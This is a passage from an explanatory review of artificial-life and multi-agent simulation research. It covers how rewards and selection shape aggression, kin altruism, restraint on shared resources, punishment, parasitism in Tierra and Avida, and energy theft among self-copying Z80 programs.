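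The reward function has no term for attacking, yet the agents first learned to attack everyone they met. As they became better at finding food, they began to reproduce and met relatives more often, so violence within families rose to a peak. Then they learned to recognise their relatives and spare them. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives eat them.

The reward explains each of these steps. Suppose a victim is carrying 20 units of food. Killing it gives the attacker 10 units, enough to live for 10 more steps. If the victim is a stranger, the attacker loses no reward by killing it. If it is a clone, the family loses a member that could have lived for 20 steps on the food it was carrying. But if the clone is too old to reproduce and the attacker can turn the 10 units into offspring, the family may still gain.

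Families trained this way quickly drove out families trained with a standard evolutionary algorithm when the two shared a world. The reward therefore produced strong competitors, but it does not match fitness exactly, because it counts copies, whereas the spread of a type depends on relative fitness. Suppose two families have ten members each, and the first takes an action that loses it one member and its rival five. The first family's reward falls from 10 to 9 per member, although its share of the population rises from 50% to 64%. Agents trained on this reward would avoid such spite, even where selection would favour it, unless the rival's losses later freed enough food to make up for their own.

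The reward also favours a high average number of copies, so in the example from Brennan and colleagues it would favour the choice that eventually wipes out the lineage. Abrantes and colleagues plan to try a reward based on the logarithm of growth, which would give far more weight to avoiding extinction. They claim only that their current reward is aligned with fitness, not that it is the best one.

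*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes further variants of the reward. One counts each related genotype once, however many agents carry it, so extra clones add no reward and only help keep the genotype from dying out. Another adds a point for each birth and subtracts one for each death, weighted by genetic similarity. Neither rewards an agent for the death of an unrelated rival.

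### When learning works against selection

A designer might reward agents for gaining energy, since energy keeps them alive. But reproduction uses energy, so agents that learn from this reward can learn not to reproduce. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) describes a population in which this happened.

The world started with 500 agents, 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. A poisonous plant drained twice as much energy as an edible one supplied. Each agent's decisions depended on inherited preferences, which stayed fixed, and on learned preferences, which it did not pass on. Agents could mate from the age of 1,000 steps, if they chose to and found a willing partner. Each parent then gave a third of its energy to the child.

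Without learning, the population died out after about 1,000 steps. Since the founders were at most 365 steps old at the start, few can have lived to reproduce, so this was hardly a fair test of evolution. With learning and a reward equal to the energy gained, the population lasted longer but had almost disappeared after 15,000 steps. Mating usually had the worst immediate result of any action, so agents learned to avoid it. They reproduced about once every 3,000 steps, while their average age was only 1,000.

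Griffioen and colleagues then replaced the energy reward for mating with a fixed one. The population survived even when this reward was zero, because almost every action other than mating and eating had a negative reward. Larger rewards generally led to more mating and better eating. The reward for mating was not heritable, so selection could not have made this correction. Griffioen and colleagues suggest making it heritable so that evolution can find a suitable value.

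Other designs avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues give a bonus of 0.2 for each birth and count both the parent's and the child's energy in the reward, so sharing energy with a child is not a loss. In Kanagawa and Doya's world, births happen automatically with a probability that depends on energy, so reproducing is not a choice that agents can learn to avoid.

Learning can also slow selection by keeping poorly adapted agents alive. Many learners in the experiment by Griffioen and colleagues never learned to tell the plants apart and survived by staying idle much of the time, which saved energy. In a milder world, where poison drained only as much energy as food supplied, populations survived with or without learning. Those without learning improved sooner at choosing plants and stored more energy, because agents that chose badly died. *The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning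 and Evolution* (Marriott and Chebib, 2014) found in a related model that selection for the ability to learn can suppress selection for reproduction.

### Inheriting harm and learning it

Harmful behaviour can enter a population because agents inherit a reward for it, or because they learn that it serves some other reward. Kanagawa and Doya's predators inherited a positive reward for eating prey. The agents in the work of Abrantes and colleagues had a reward that counted only living relatives, and they learned that killing strangers was a good way to increase it.

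An inherited taste for attacking and a learned habit of attacking can produce the same behaviour until conditions change. Suppose agents in two populations attack their neighbours and take their food, but one population finds attacking itself rewarding and the other is rewarded only by food. If the victims' food becomes worthless, the agents rewarded only by food can stop attacking within a lifetime. Those with a taste for attacking will carry on, and the taste will become rarer only over generations, if attacking lowers their fitness. Agents that inherit a habit of attacking, but no taste for it, will start life as attackers and can then unlearn the habit.

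Harmful behaviour is also harder to remove by selection when it is learned. If every agent inherits the same reward for food, those that have learned to attack may not differ from the rest in any heritable trait. Removing them makes attacks rarer for a while, but their replacements can learn to attack too. To prevent this, a designer has to change how much agents gain by attacking or what they find rewarding.

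If attacking is hard to learn and remains advantageous for long enough, the Baldwin effect can make it inborn. Shielding can allow a taste for harm to persist while peaceful habits are inborn and agents rarely depend on learning, because the taste then hardly affects what they do. If the world changes and the old habits stop working, the agents will have to learn new ones, and that taste will guide what they learn.

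## Sharing a common resource: when greed spreads and when restraint survives

An agent can harm others it never meets by eating food that would otherwise have grown into more. Suppose 100 agents feed from one stock, and a piece of food left alone today becomes three pieces by the time anyone eats it. An agent that eats the piece now gains 1. If it waits, it can expect only a hundredth of the three pieces, or 0.03. Eating now deprives the other 99 agents of almost three pieces in total, but each of them loses only 0.03. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 as the *tragedy of the commons*.

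Selection can favour greed even when self-interest favours restraint. If only two agents share the stock, each can expect 1.5 pieces from waiting, compared with one from eating now, so a self-interested agent would wait. But if those two are the whole population, eating now leaves one agent with a piece and the other with none, whereas waiting leaves them level. In the replicator equation, a loss that falls equally on everyone lowers f_i and f̄ by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change. In a *well-mixed population*, where any two agents are equally likely to meet and all draw on the same stock, selection therefore favours the greedy type however large the shared loss.

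### Fast and efficient use

Greed can also take the form of waste. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, studied how cells turn food into ATP, the molecule that fuels them. Cells that make ATP quickly generally get less of it from each unit of food. Pfeiffer and colleagues argued that these fast, wasteful cells can have the advantage when cells compete for shared food. Using food slowly and efficiently is then a form of cooperation, which may evolve in spatially structured environments.

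A small example shows why structure matters. Suppose a fast agent eats 4 units of food a round and gets 0.5 units of energy from each unit, while an efficient agent eats 2 and gets 0.8 from each. The fast agent gains 2 units of energy a round and the efficient one 1.6. If making a copy takes 20 units of energy and there is no upkeep, the fast type grows by 10% a round and the efficient type by 8%. If 100 of each start on a patch with 10,000 units of food that does not grow back, the food runs out after about ten and a half rounds, leaving about 272 fast agents and 224 efficient ones. The fast type has risen from 50% to 55% of the population.

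If 200 fast agents live on one patch and 200 efficient agents on another, and each patch has 10,000 units of food, the fast patch ends with 450 agents and the efficient patch with 600, so the efficient type makes up 57% of the total. The agents are the same as before, but the food that an efficient agent saves now goes to other efficient agents. But the patches have to stay separate long enough. After eight rounds, the fast patch would have 429 agents and the efficient patch only 370, so mixing them then would again favour the wasteful fast agents.

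The trade-off between speed and efficiency does not appear everywhere. *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* found a strong trade-off among yeast grown on limited sugar, but it disappeared when the researchers included yeast grown on plentiful sugar. In a model of yeast metabolism, *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* found that a group could be most productive with a mix of fast and efficient users, rather than efficient users alone.

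### From overuse to extinction

A greedy population can survive, though at a smaller size, if its food supply doesn't depend on what the agents do. For example, if 1,000 units of food arrive each round and each agent needs 1 unit of energy to live, the supply supports 800 efficient agents or 500 fast, greedy ones.

The danger is greater when the supply depends on the agents' own behaviour. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* describes soil microbes that release enzymes, which break dead matter down into dissolved food that any microbe nearby can absorb. A mutant that spends a fraction φ′ of its resources on enzymes grows at the rate

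(1 − φ′)g(d) − m

Here d is the level of dissolved food, g(d) is the growth that this level allows, and m is the death rate. While the mutant is rare, the other microbes' enzymes determine d, so the mutant always grows faster by making less enzyme. Each successful mutant makes a little less enzyme than the type it replaces, until the population can no longer feed itself.

Biologists call it *evolutionary suicide* when a population adapts in a way that undermines its own survival. This occurs in many kinds of ecological model, but field and laboratory researchers have paid it little attention, according to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life-history intraguild predation systems*. Chance can delay or prevent it in a finite population, because a mutant that contributes less may disappear before it spreads.

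### Foragers on a regrowing map

The world of Hamon and colleagues has both kinds of supply. Food appears in any empty cell with a probability of 0.00005 per step. Next to existing food, the probability is up to about 40 times higher, depending on the region. On a map of 80,000 cells, the first process yields about four pieces of food a step. Since an agent needs one piece every 40 steps, this would support at most 160 agents, even if they found all of it. A larger population can last only if some food remains uneaten long enough to spread.

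In the run that Hamon and colleagues analysed most closely, the early agents stripped most of the map, leaving a few patches, especially in the corners. After about 200,000 of the million steps, agents that stayed beside a patch and ate sparingly became more common. They coexisted with travellers, which crossed the map in straight lines and ate whatever they found. In a second run, the agents destroyed the patches almost completely, so an agent had little to gain from restraint. Most of that population lived by travelling between scattered pieces of new food.

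Hamon and colleagues tested whether individual agents adjusted how readily they ate to the amount of food around them. They put 50 evolved agents, one at a time, into small worlds where food did not grow back, and counted how often each agent ate when food was in view during each 20-step period. Nine of the 50 ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. This habit makes sense on the original map, where a dense patch spreads faster and is worth keeping.

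The researchers then repeated the test with plentiful food and let the agents reproduce. Once new agents appeared, average consumption per agent rose by a statistically significant amount. Later the group slowed down again, and its members spread out and stayed near food without eating it. The researchers provide a video of this slowdown but report no measurement of it. An agent's weights do not change during its life, so the rise and the slowdown mainly reflect how the evolved networks responded to the presence of other agents. Hamon and colleagues conclude that competition made the restrained agents greedier. But the average covers all 50 agents, including the 41 that had shown no such restraint, so it cannot show which agents ate more.

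### Cooperation by mistake

Agents can learn to cooperate even when each would earn more by not cooperating. Mintz and Fu studied this in *public goods games*, in which each agent chooses whether to pay 1 to contribute, and everyone receives the same reward, which depends on the number of contributors. In one version, five agents play and each contribution adds 0.9 to everyone's reward, so contributing loses an agent 0.1 but brings the group a net gain of 3.5. If all five contribute, each earns 3.5. If one of them stops, it earns 3.6 and the others earn 2.6 each.

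The agents use *Q-learning*, in which each agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The temperature setting controls how often it tries the other one. An agent with accurate estimates would value contributing 0.1 less than not contributing. At the temperature of 0.5 that Mintz and Fu used, it would contribute 1/(1 + e^(0.1/0.5)) of the time, or 45%. In their simulations without births or deaths, agents that learned fast and gave little weight to future rewards contributed 85% of the time.

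Mintz and Fu point out that an agent's payoff depends mostly on what the others do. An agent that contributes while the others do too receives a high reward and presumably credits its own contribution. This kind of cooperation could disappear if agents learned to separate their own effect from everyone else's. Making behaviour more random by raising the temperature increased contributions at first, but then reduced them towards 50%, the level of pure chance.

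When Mintz and Fu added births and deaths, faster replacement either raised contributions or made no difference, depending on the temperature. But the heritable trait they studied was the temperature. If agents inherited the habit of contributing instead, selection within a group would work against it. Everyone in the group receives the same reward, so an agent that never contributes earns exactly 1 more per round than one that always does. At a selection strength of 1, this makes it 2.7 times as likely to be the parent of the next newcomer. It has the same advantage even if each contribution adds 1.1 to everyone's reward, so that contributors gain more than they give. Withholding a contribution then lowers an agent's own earnings by 0.1 but lowers each rival's by 1.1.

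### Hamilton's rule

For selection to favour restraint, its benefits have to reach other restrained agents more often than greedy ones. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton expressed this condition as a rule. A helpful trait spreads by selection if

rb > c

Here c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness here measures *assortment*, the tendency of agents to meet others of their own type more often than they would by chance, so it does not require a family tie.

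The rule follows from counting encounters. Suppose a fraction p of the population helps, and each agent meets its own type with probability r and a random agent otherwise. A helper then meets another helper with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a non-helper meets a helper with probability (1 − r)p. Their average payoffs are

helper: b[r + (1 − r)p] − c

non-helper: b(1 − r)p

The difference is rb − c, whatever the value of p. Relatedness is therefore the proportion of helpers among the partners of helpers, minus the proportion among the partners of non-helpers. If these are 70% and 30%, r is 0.4. (*Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* defines it for groups of any size, as the slope of a regression of partners' types on an agent's own type.)

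In the shared-stock example, an agent that leaves a piece of food loses about 1 and the others gain about 3, so restraint spreads if r is greater than a third. In a well-mixed population r is zero. Separating the fast and efficient agents into their own patches raised it to one.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller tested Hamilton's rule on simulated robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011). Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a white wall. For each item, a robot's inherited neural network determined whether it kept a reward worth c or gave it up so that the other seven could split a reward worth b. The researchers varied the proportion of clones in the groups to set relatedness, r, at roughly 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They combined these values with five ratios of c to b and evolved 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination. Sharing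 became common whenever r was greater than c/b and stayed rare whenever r was smaller. When the two were equal, the level of sharing drifted and differed widely between populations.

This is a demanding test, because the usual derivations assume that mutations have small effects, and here over 40% of the mutations tested changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. The costs and benefits were fixed, however, and the researchers formed new groups in every generation from robots selected across the whole population, so relatives competed with each other for places in the next generation no more than strangers did.

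When agents live on a map, assortment usually comes from offspring staying near their parents, but those offspring often compete with each other for food and space. If help lets a neighbour raise more young, those young can then crowd out the helper's own. *Resource availability and adjustment of social behaviour influence patterns of inequality* subtracts this loss as a separate term in Hamilton's rule. In one standard network model, an agent dies at random and its neighbours compete to fill the gap. *Close spatial arrangement of mutants favors and disfavors fixation* notes that weak selection in this model favours helping all one's neighbours only if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds the average number of neighbours, so with four neighbours the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

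The rule is also little help in predicting what will happen next. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that its most general form covers every case of natural selection, so how much it explains is open to debate. As restraint spreads or food runs low, r, b and c can all change, so selection may stop favouring restraint.

### Feeding the young

Hamon and colleagues suggest that kinship may explain their agents' restraint. Offspring are born in the same cell as their parent, so they often get the food it leaves uneaten. Hamon and colleagues did not test this explanation, but *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* tested a more direct form of help in a similar world.

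An agent can give a neighbour 20 units of energy, the value of one plant. Agents younger than 100 steps are infants and cannot reproduce. Each agent can see which others are infants and which are its own offspring. It receives no reward for feeding them, and it loses as much energy as the infant gains. But a child inherits its parent's weights with only slight changes, so their relatedness, r, is close to one, and selection favours the gift if the energy adds more to the child's fitness than it takes from the parent's.

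To raise the benefit, the researchers ran versions in which infants got less energy from each plant, failed more often at eating, or failed more often at moving. They estimated the benefit from how much longer fed infants lived than unfed ones. Where the benefit was larger, agents fed others more often and favoured their own offspring more strongly. The estimated benefit accounted for about a quarter of the variation in feeding, measured on a logarithmic scale. The benefit estimate may be partly an artefact, since an infant that dies immediately has little chance of being fed.

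Two further experiments tested recognition and closeness separately. In one, agents could not tell their own offspring from other infants. In the other, they could, but each child was born at a random place on the map. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and how much feeding occurred, and random birthplaces weakened it more. This kind of help therefore fails when infants can manage alone, because the food is then worth little more to them than to the parent, and it becomes much less likely when families scatter. Software agents that start on whichever machine is free would need something other than birthplace to keep them close to a parent.

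### Evolving a concern for others

Learning agents need a reason to help others within their own lifetimes. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) asked whether evolution could supply that reason as an internal reward. Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played two games. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and stop growing where none are left. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and the game gives no reward for cleaning.

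Each agent learned from the apples it collected and from an internal reward. A very small neural network calculated this reward from the recent earnings of all five players, and the network's weights evolved. An agent could therefore find the success of others rewarding, unpleasant or irrelevant.

Without internal rewards, agents earned nothing in Cleanup, and in Harvest they ate the apples as fast as they could. When groups formed at random and selection depended on individual earnings, giving each agent its own reward network did not help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. An agent that cared about the others could make the group richer, but selfish members shared the gains without giving anything up.

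Wang and colleagues then grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, and the agents earned far more in both games. Grouping had no such effect on agents without internal rewards. It allowed selection to favour concern for others, but only if agents could inherit some such concern. The method also depends on an accurate measure of cooperation. In Cleanup this was the time spent cleaning, but in Harvest it was how far an agent's earnings fell below the group's average, so an agent that was simply bad at foraging could be counted as cooperative.

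The other successful arrangement needed no such measure. All five players in a game used the same reward network. The researchers selected reward networks by the group's total earnings and the rest of each agent by its individual earnings. Even when grouped at random, these agents did as well as those grouped by cooperation. In Hamilton's terms, relatedness within a group was 1 for the reward network, whatever it was for the rest of the agent. A selfish reward network could not gain at the expense of less selfish ones in the same game, because all the players shared it.

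Outside such an experiment, someone would have to enforce that sharing. In a population where agents live on their own earnings, a mutation could give one agent a more selfish reward, which could lead it to take more than its partners and leave more copies. Wang and colleagues also gave their agents exact knowledge of each other's earnings. An agent that could hide or understate its income might get its partners to hold back on its behalf.

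### Punishment

Punishment is meant to reduce the reward for greed rather than increase the reward for restraint, and it deters overuse only if it falls on the agents that overuse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a player could give up 1 unit of reward to tag another, which then lost 50. Agents without internal rewards still overused the orchard. In Harvest, agents with individual reward networks tagged each other more and earned less than those with the best shared networks.

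*Normative Feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2025) simulates agents that can fine each other for taking too much food. The simulation starts with 100 agents and 1,000 units of food. The supply of new food cycles between 0 and 20 units per step, with an average of 10. Each agent needs 0.1 units per step for upkeep, so the average supply can cover the upkeep of 100 agents. Each agent inherits a bite size and a limit on how much it tolerates others taking. It checks the ten agents that ate before it and fines any that exceeded its limit. For each fine, the offender loses 0.6 units and the punisher loses 0.06. An agent fined ten times for one meal would lose 6 units, far more than most early agents could gain from a larger bite.

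The bite size and the limit also vary with the agent's mood, a number that rises and falls with events such as hunger, energy gains and seeing others punished. Inherited weights determine how each event affects mood and how mood affects behaviour, so evolution can change how an agent behaves in a bad mood.

Anagnou and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times with punishment and 1,000 times without. In almost every run without punishment, bite sizes rose to a similarly high level. These agents evolved to eat more when they were losing energy, and their populations grew while food was plentiful and collapsed when it ran short. With punishment, agents evolved to eat less when they were losing energy, which was often a sign that they had been fined. Artificially improving the agents' mood made them eat more on average, although some populations responded differently.

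Punishment did not always lead to restraint. Bite sizes settled at widely different levels, because an agent can avoid fines by eating little or make up for them by eating a lot. Only some runs with punishment avoided the cycle of growth and collapse. The population curves that Anagnou and colleagues present come from runs selected for strong punishment and careful use of food. Even these populations stayed very small, because every fine destroyed energy that could have supported another agent.

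Punishment is also open to free-riding, because the punisher gives up 0.06 units for each fine while everyone benefits from the food it saves. An agent with a higher limit keeps those units and still benefits from the restraint that others enforce, so tolerance can spread until too few punishers remain. Anagnou and colleagues suggest that agents could instead send a signal that lowers an offender's mood, which would use fewer resources than a fine. They have not simulated this, and they expect that it could also fail. "Emotional free-riders" might evolve to ignore the signal, and other agents might use it to curb their rivals' appetite and take the food themselves.

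### Helping relatives, attacking strangers

If restraint depends on relatedness, a designer could build relatedness into the agents' rewards. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* tested this with 64 Q-learning agents, one for every possible sequence of six genes with two variants each. Every agent played every other in a game where helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus the other player's payoff multiplied by h, the fraction of genes they shared.

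Helping therefore changes the helper's reward by hb − c, and the agents learned to help those for whom h was greater than c/b. Without the added term, they never helped anyone. The match with Hamilton's rule is built into the reward, so the experiment shows that the agents learned the rewarded behaviour, but not that selection would produce such a reward.

The same reward can favour harm. Suppose an attack gains the attacker 4 units and takes 10 from the victim. If they share a fraction h of their genes, the attacker's reward changes by 4 − 10h, so attacking increases it when they share less than 40%. In one case the paper describes, type A shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, but B and C share only 20% with each other. If food becomes so scarce that cooperation is worthwhile only above 50%, A can cooperate with both, while B and C will probably learn to attack each other. A might then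 mediate between them or join one in wiping out the other. The researchers have yet to test these predictions in a world with food and fighting.

Relatedness can make restraint and aggression spread together. A family that leaves food to regrow benefits only if its own members eat most of it later. If strangers can reach the food, the family loses what it saved, unless it drives them off or kills them. It gains more from attacking them when it has more food saved. A designer who groups related agents to prevent overuse may therefore find less conflict within groups and more between them.

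This reward at least leaves an agent indifferent to others with which it shares no genes. But *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* explains that, under selection, relatedness is measured against the population average. Relatedness can therefore be negative, and selection can then favour harming another agent even when the attacker gains nothing directly.

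## Stealing energy and computing time

An agent that leaves food to regrow may still lose what it has gathered if another agent can take it directly. Among self-copying programs, processor time, or the energy needed to obtain it, is the resource worth taking, because each copy takes many instructions to make.

### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, in which all the programs share one block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. A program can write only to the space it occupies and to the space it has reserved for its next offspring, but it can read and run any other program's code. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the computer runs a few instructions on each processor in turn.

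The ancestor, which is 80 instructions long, first finds its length by searching for the patterns that mark its beginning and end and subtracting one address from the other. It then reserves a space of that length, searches for another pattern to find its copying code, and calls that code, which moves the instructions across one at a time.

The first parasites came from an error in this self-measurement. Changing a single bit could turn the pattern at the start of the copying code into the one that marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45, so its offspring had no copying code. But if a normal program lay within a few hundred instructions, the offspring found that program's copying code and used it to copy itself.

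The parasite ran this code on its own processor, so the host lost no processor time. It harmed the host only by competing with it, and it competed well because copying its 45 instructions took little more than half as long as copying the host's 80. This advantage depended on how Tierra shared out processor time. Equal turns favour short programs, and Ray studied the parasites under settings that favoured small size. Tierra can also give longer programs proportionally longer turns, which removes the advantage.

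Parasites could not replace their hosts completely. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from any copying code to reproduce. Their failed searches counted as errors, which moved them up the queue for removal, and the hosts recovered. With mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

With mutation on, hosts evolved defences. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the 45-instruction parasite, which soon died out when Ray placed it between two of them. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance. Other hosts became *hyperparasites*, which exploit parasites. Normal copying code returns control to the program that called it, but a hyperparasite's code kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced the parasite's location and length with its own. The parasite's processor then made copies of the hyperparasite. Hyperparasites could steal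 processor time this way only from programs that ran other programs' code.

Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Some of them came to depend on each other. One type, 61 instructions long, could copy itself only next to a similar program, because its search for its own beginning went through its neighbour's end. Then cheats evolved, 27 instructions long, which sat between two such programs and captured control as it passed.

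Parasites could also preserve diversity. In one comparison, Ray started with self-copying programs of 20 different lengths and no mutation. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he added a parasite, 15 host lengths remained.

### Parasites in Avida

In Avida, experimenters supply the parasites. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that free-living programs there cannot evolve into parasites, or parasites into free-living programs. Avida experiments can therefore show how theft changes the victims, but not whether theft would have evolved on its own.

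*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) compared 50 populations that had parasites with 50 that did not. Hosts obtained resources by performing any of nine logic functions on binary numbers. A parasite could infect a host if the two shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor cycles to copy itself. The researchers measured a function's complexity by the number of basic operations it requires, from one for the simplest to five for EQU, which checks whether binary digits are equal. The shortest program for EQU needs nearly 20 instructions that work together precisely.

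Although harder functions earned a host no extra resources, EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites, but more complex than those that never had any.

Parasites evolved to perform four or five functions each, including some that most hosts had abandoned. To escape them, a host therefore had to find a function that few parasites could perform, and this was usually a harder one. If parasites had not evolved this range, hosts could have switched back and forth between two simple functions, with the parasites following. Hosts mostly kept to one function, since each additional one gave parasites another way to infect them.

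To test this explanation, Zaman and colleagues removed the diversity. They picked a single host that resisted the current parasite, then a single parasite that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. These hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. In another test, hosts faced either a fixed mix of parasites from an earlier run or a replay of how that mix had changed. Both groups of hosts evolved more complexity than hosts without parasites, but less than hosts whose parasites could respond to them.

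Hosts that had evolved with parasites could also adapt more easily. Mutations that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in these hosts, so their descendants could escape parasites more quickly. Such defences usually did not end the theft, since parasites died out in only 12 of the 50 populations. They also had a drawback, because performing more functions, or harder ones, requires a larger genome and slows reproduction, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*.

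### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that copies itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with random code instead. Their main experiment used 131,072 programs of 64 bytes, written in a minimal language whose ten instructions could move along the code, change a byte, copy a byte or form a loop. In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran the combined code, and split the result back into two programs. There was no score, and no program was added or removed, but a program could change itself and its partner.

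Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. They were rarely present from the start. They took over within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, compared with 22% of runs when the researchers planted one working copier among the random programs. Without random mutation, and with a fixed sequence of pairings, copiers still took over in about half the runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

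Copiers do not appear in every language. None appeared in SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, even after billions of executions, although a hand-written copier could spread once it was added. The shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. A variant of the language allowed a 25-byte copier, but none appeared there either. The researchers suggest that copiers may have to be short to arise by chance.

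Copying code continues to evolve once it exists. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) used 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real 8-bit processor. Programs that solved a mathematical task were more likely to interact with others, but still had to copy themselves. The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and their spread reduced the number of tasks solved. Later copiers needed only a few bytes, which left room for solving tasks. They also tolerated mutations better and spread even without tasks, though more slowly.

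In all these worlds of random code, a program reproduces by overwriting its partner, so one program disappears for every copy made, even if no program takes another's energy.

### When every instruction costs energy

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) gave such programs an energy balance and a way to steal energy from each other. The population consists of 16,384 Z80 programs, each starting as 32 random bytes. In every round, each program receives 24 units of energy, up to a maximum balance of 255, and is paired with either a random program or one of its four neighbours on a grid. The two programs form a ring of 64 bytes. Each runs on its own processor and can read and change the whole ring.

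Every instruction, even an invalid one, uses 1 unit of energy. A program's chance of running the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so a program with 100 units is twice as likely to run it as a partner with 50. To reproduce, a program must copy its code over its partner's before energy or time runs out. The computer then cuts the ring in two and returns both halves to the population.

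The researchers added an instruction called STEAL, which takes a fixed amount of energy from the partner. The thief receives 80% of it and the rest is lost. Suppose that copying costs 11 units and each theft takes 16. If neither program steals, each gains 24 − 11 = 13 units. If only one steals, it gains a further 12.8 and its partner loses 16. If both steal, each gains 12.8 and loses 16. A program's change in energy is therefore:

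| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 13 | −3 |
| Program steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

A program gains 12.8 more units by stealing, whatever its partner does, yet both programs are better off if neither steals than if both do, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*. If programs were copied in proportion to the energy they gained, thieves would take over a well-mixed population.

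The figure of 11 units for copying is optimistic because it is based on the shortest copier the researchers could write by hand, which is 11 bytes long. In an encounter that Jha and colleagues print step by step, the winner used 32 units to copy all 32 of its bytes, more than one round's supply. Units saved from earlier rounds therefore matter more than the table suggests.

### Why thieves did not take over

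Stealing became rare in the main experiments, which lasted six million rounds, even though partners were random. This happened at every theft size tested and when programs could set the size themselves. Jha and colleagues offer two explanations. Thieves may destroy so much energy that they cannot finish copying, and programs that do not steal may save energy over several rounds, which lets them act faster than thieves and overwrite them.

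For the first explanation, they derive a condition under which a thief runs out of energy:

2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ)

Here ε is the income per round, L is the number of copying steps, α is the efficiency of theft, and δ is the amount stolen per step. The left side is the pair's energy if neither program has savings. On the right, each step uses 1 unit and destroys a further (1 − α)δ. With an income of 24, 11 copying steps and an efficiency of 80%, stealing 16 units per step uses up 46.2 of the pair's 48 units, so the thief can just finish copying. Stealing 17 per step would require 48.4, so the energy would run out first.

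This calculation overstates the damage because it assumes that the thief can take the full amount at every step. A victim with 24 units has nothing left after two thefts of up to 16. The thief keeps 80% of what it takes, so only 4.8 units are lost, and the remaining 43.2 are more than enough for 11 steps. Starvation is more plausible when two thieves meet, because they can steal the same energy back and forth and lose a fifth of it each time.

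The printed encounter illustrates the second explanation. A copier with 200 units of energy met a thief with 157. The thief stole twice and soon had more energy than the copier, but the copier had already overwritten the thief's first instruction. This change sent the thief's processor to an instruction that halted it, and the copier then replaced the whole program. The encounter shows that changing a partner's code can defeat a thief. Because of the thief's energy lead, it is not a clear example of savings winning the contest. It also does not show how often such defences succeed.

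### Invasion and parameter tests

Jha and colleagues ran an invasion test to check whether constant mutation was breaking the thieves' code. They switched mutation off, put working copiers into 1% of a random population, and independently put the STEAL instruction into 1%. Thieves remained below 20% of the population. There was significantly less stealing with thefts of 32 than of 16, which fits the idea that large thefts starve thieves.

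But most of the programs with a planted STEAL could not copy themselves. If the two placements were independent, only about two of the 16,384 programs would have received both. The test therefore shows that theft did not take over from a very weak start. A harder test would put working thieves into a population of established copiers that do not steal.

Jha and colleagues also varied the amount stolen and the share that thieves kept, running each of 24 combinations ten times. Thieves made up 21% of the population on average when they kept a quarter of what they took, and 20% when they kept 95%. They conclude that wasteful theft alone cannot explain why thieves stay in the minority.

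The same result also counts against starvation as the main explanation. According to their condition, every theft size except the smallest should starve the thief at 25% efficiency, while none should at 95%, so thieves should have been much more common at 95%.

Nor did larger thefts make thieves steadily rarer:

| Energy taken per theft | Average share of thieves |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11% |
| 8 | 17% |
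| 16 | 31% |
| 24 | 7.5% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 30% |

The share fell sharply between 16 and 24, near the predicted limit for an efficiency of 80%, but then rose again. The amount a thief received was weakly related to how common thieves were, with a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

This experiment shortened STEAL from two bytes to one, which made it easier for mutation to create and harder to destroy. An average of 20% of programs were thieves, so selection did not remove theft. A random 32-byte program has about a 12% chance of containing any particular byte, but only about a 0.05% chance of containing a particular pair of bytes in order. Stealing may therefore have been so rare in the main experiments partly because the two-byte instruction seldom appeared.

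### Neighbours, unequal energy and paid work

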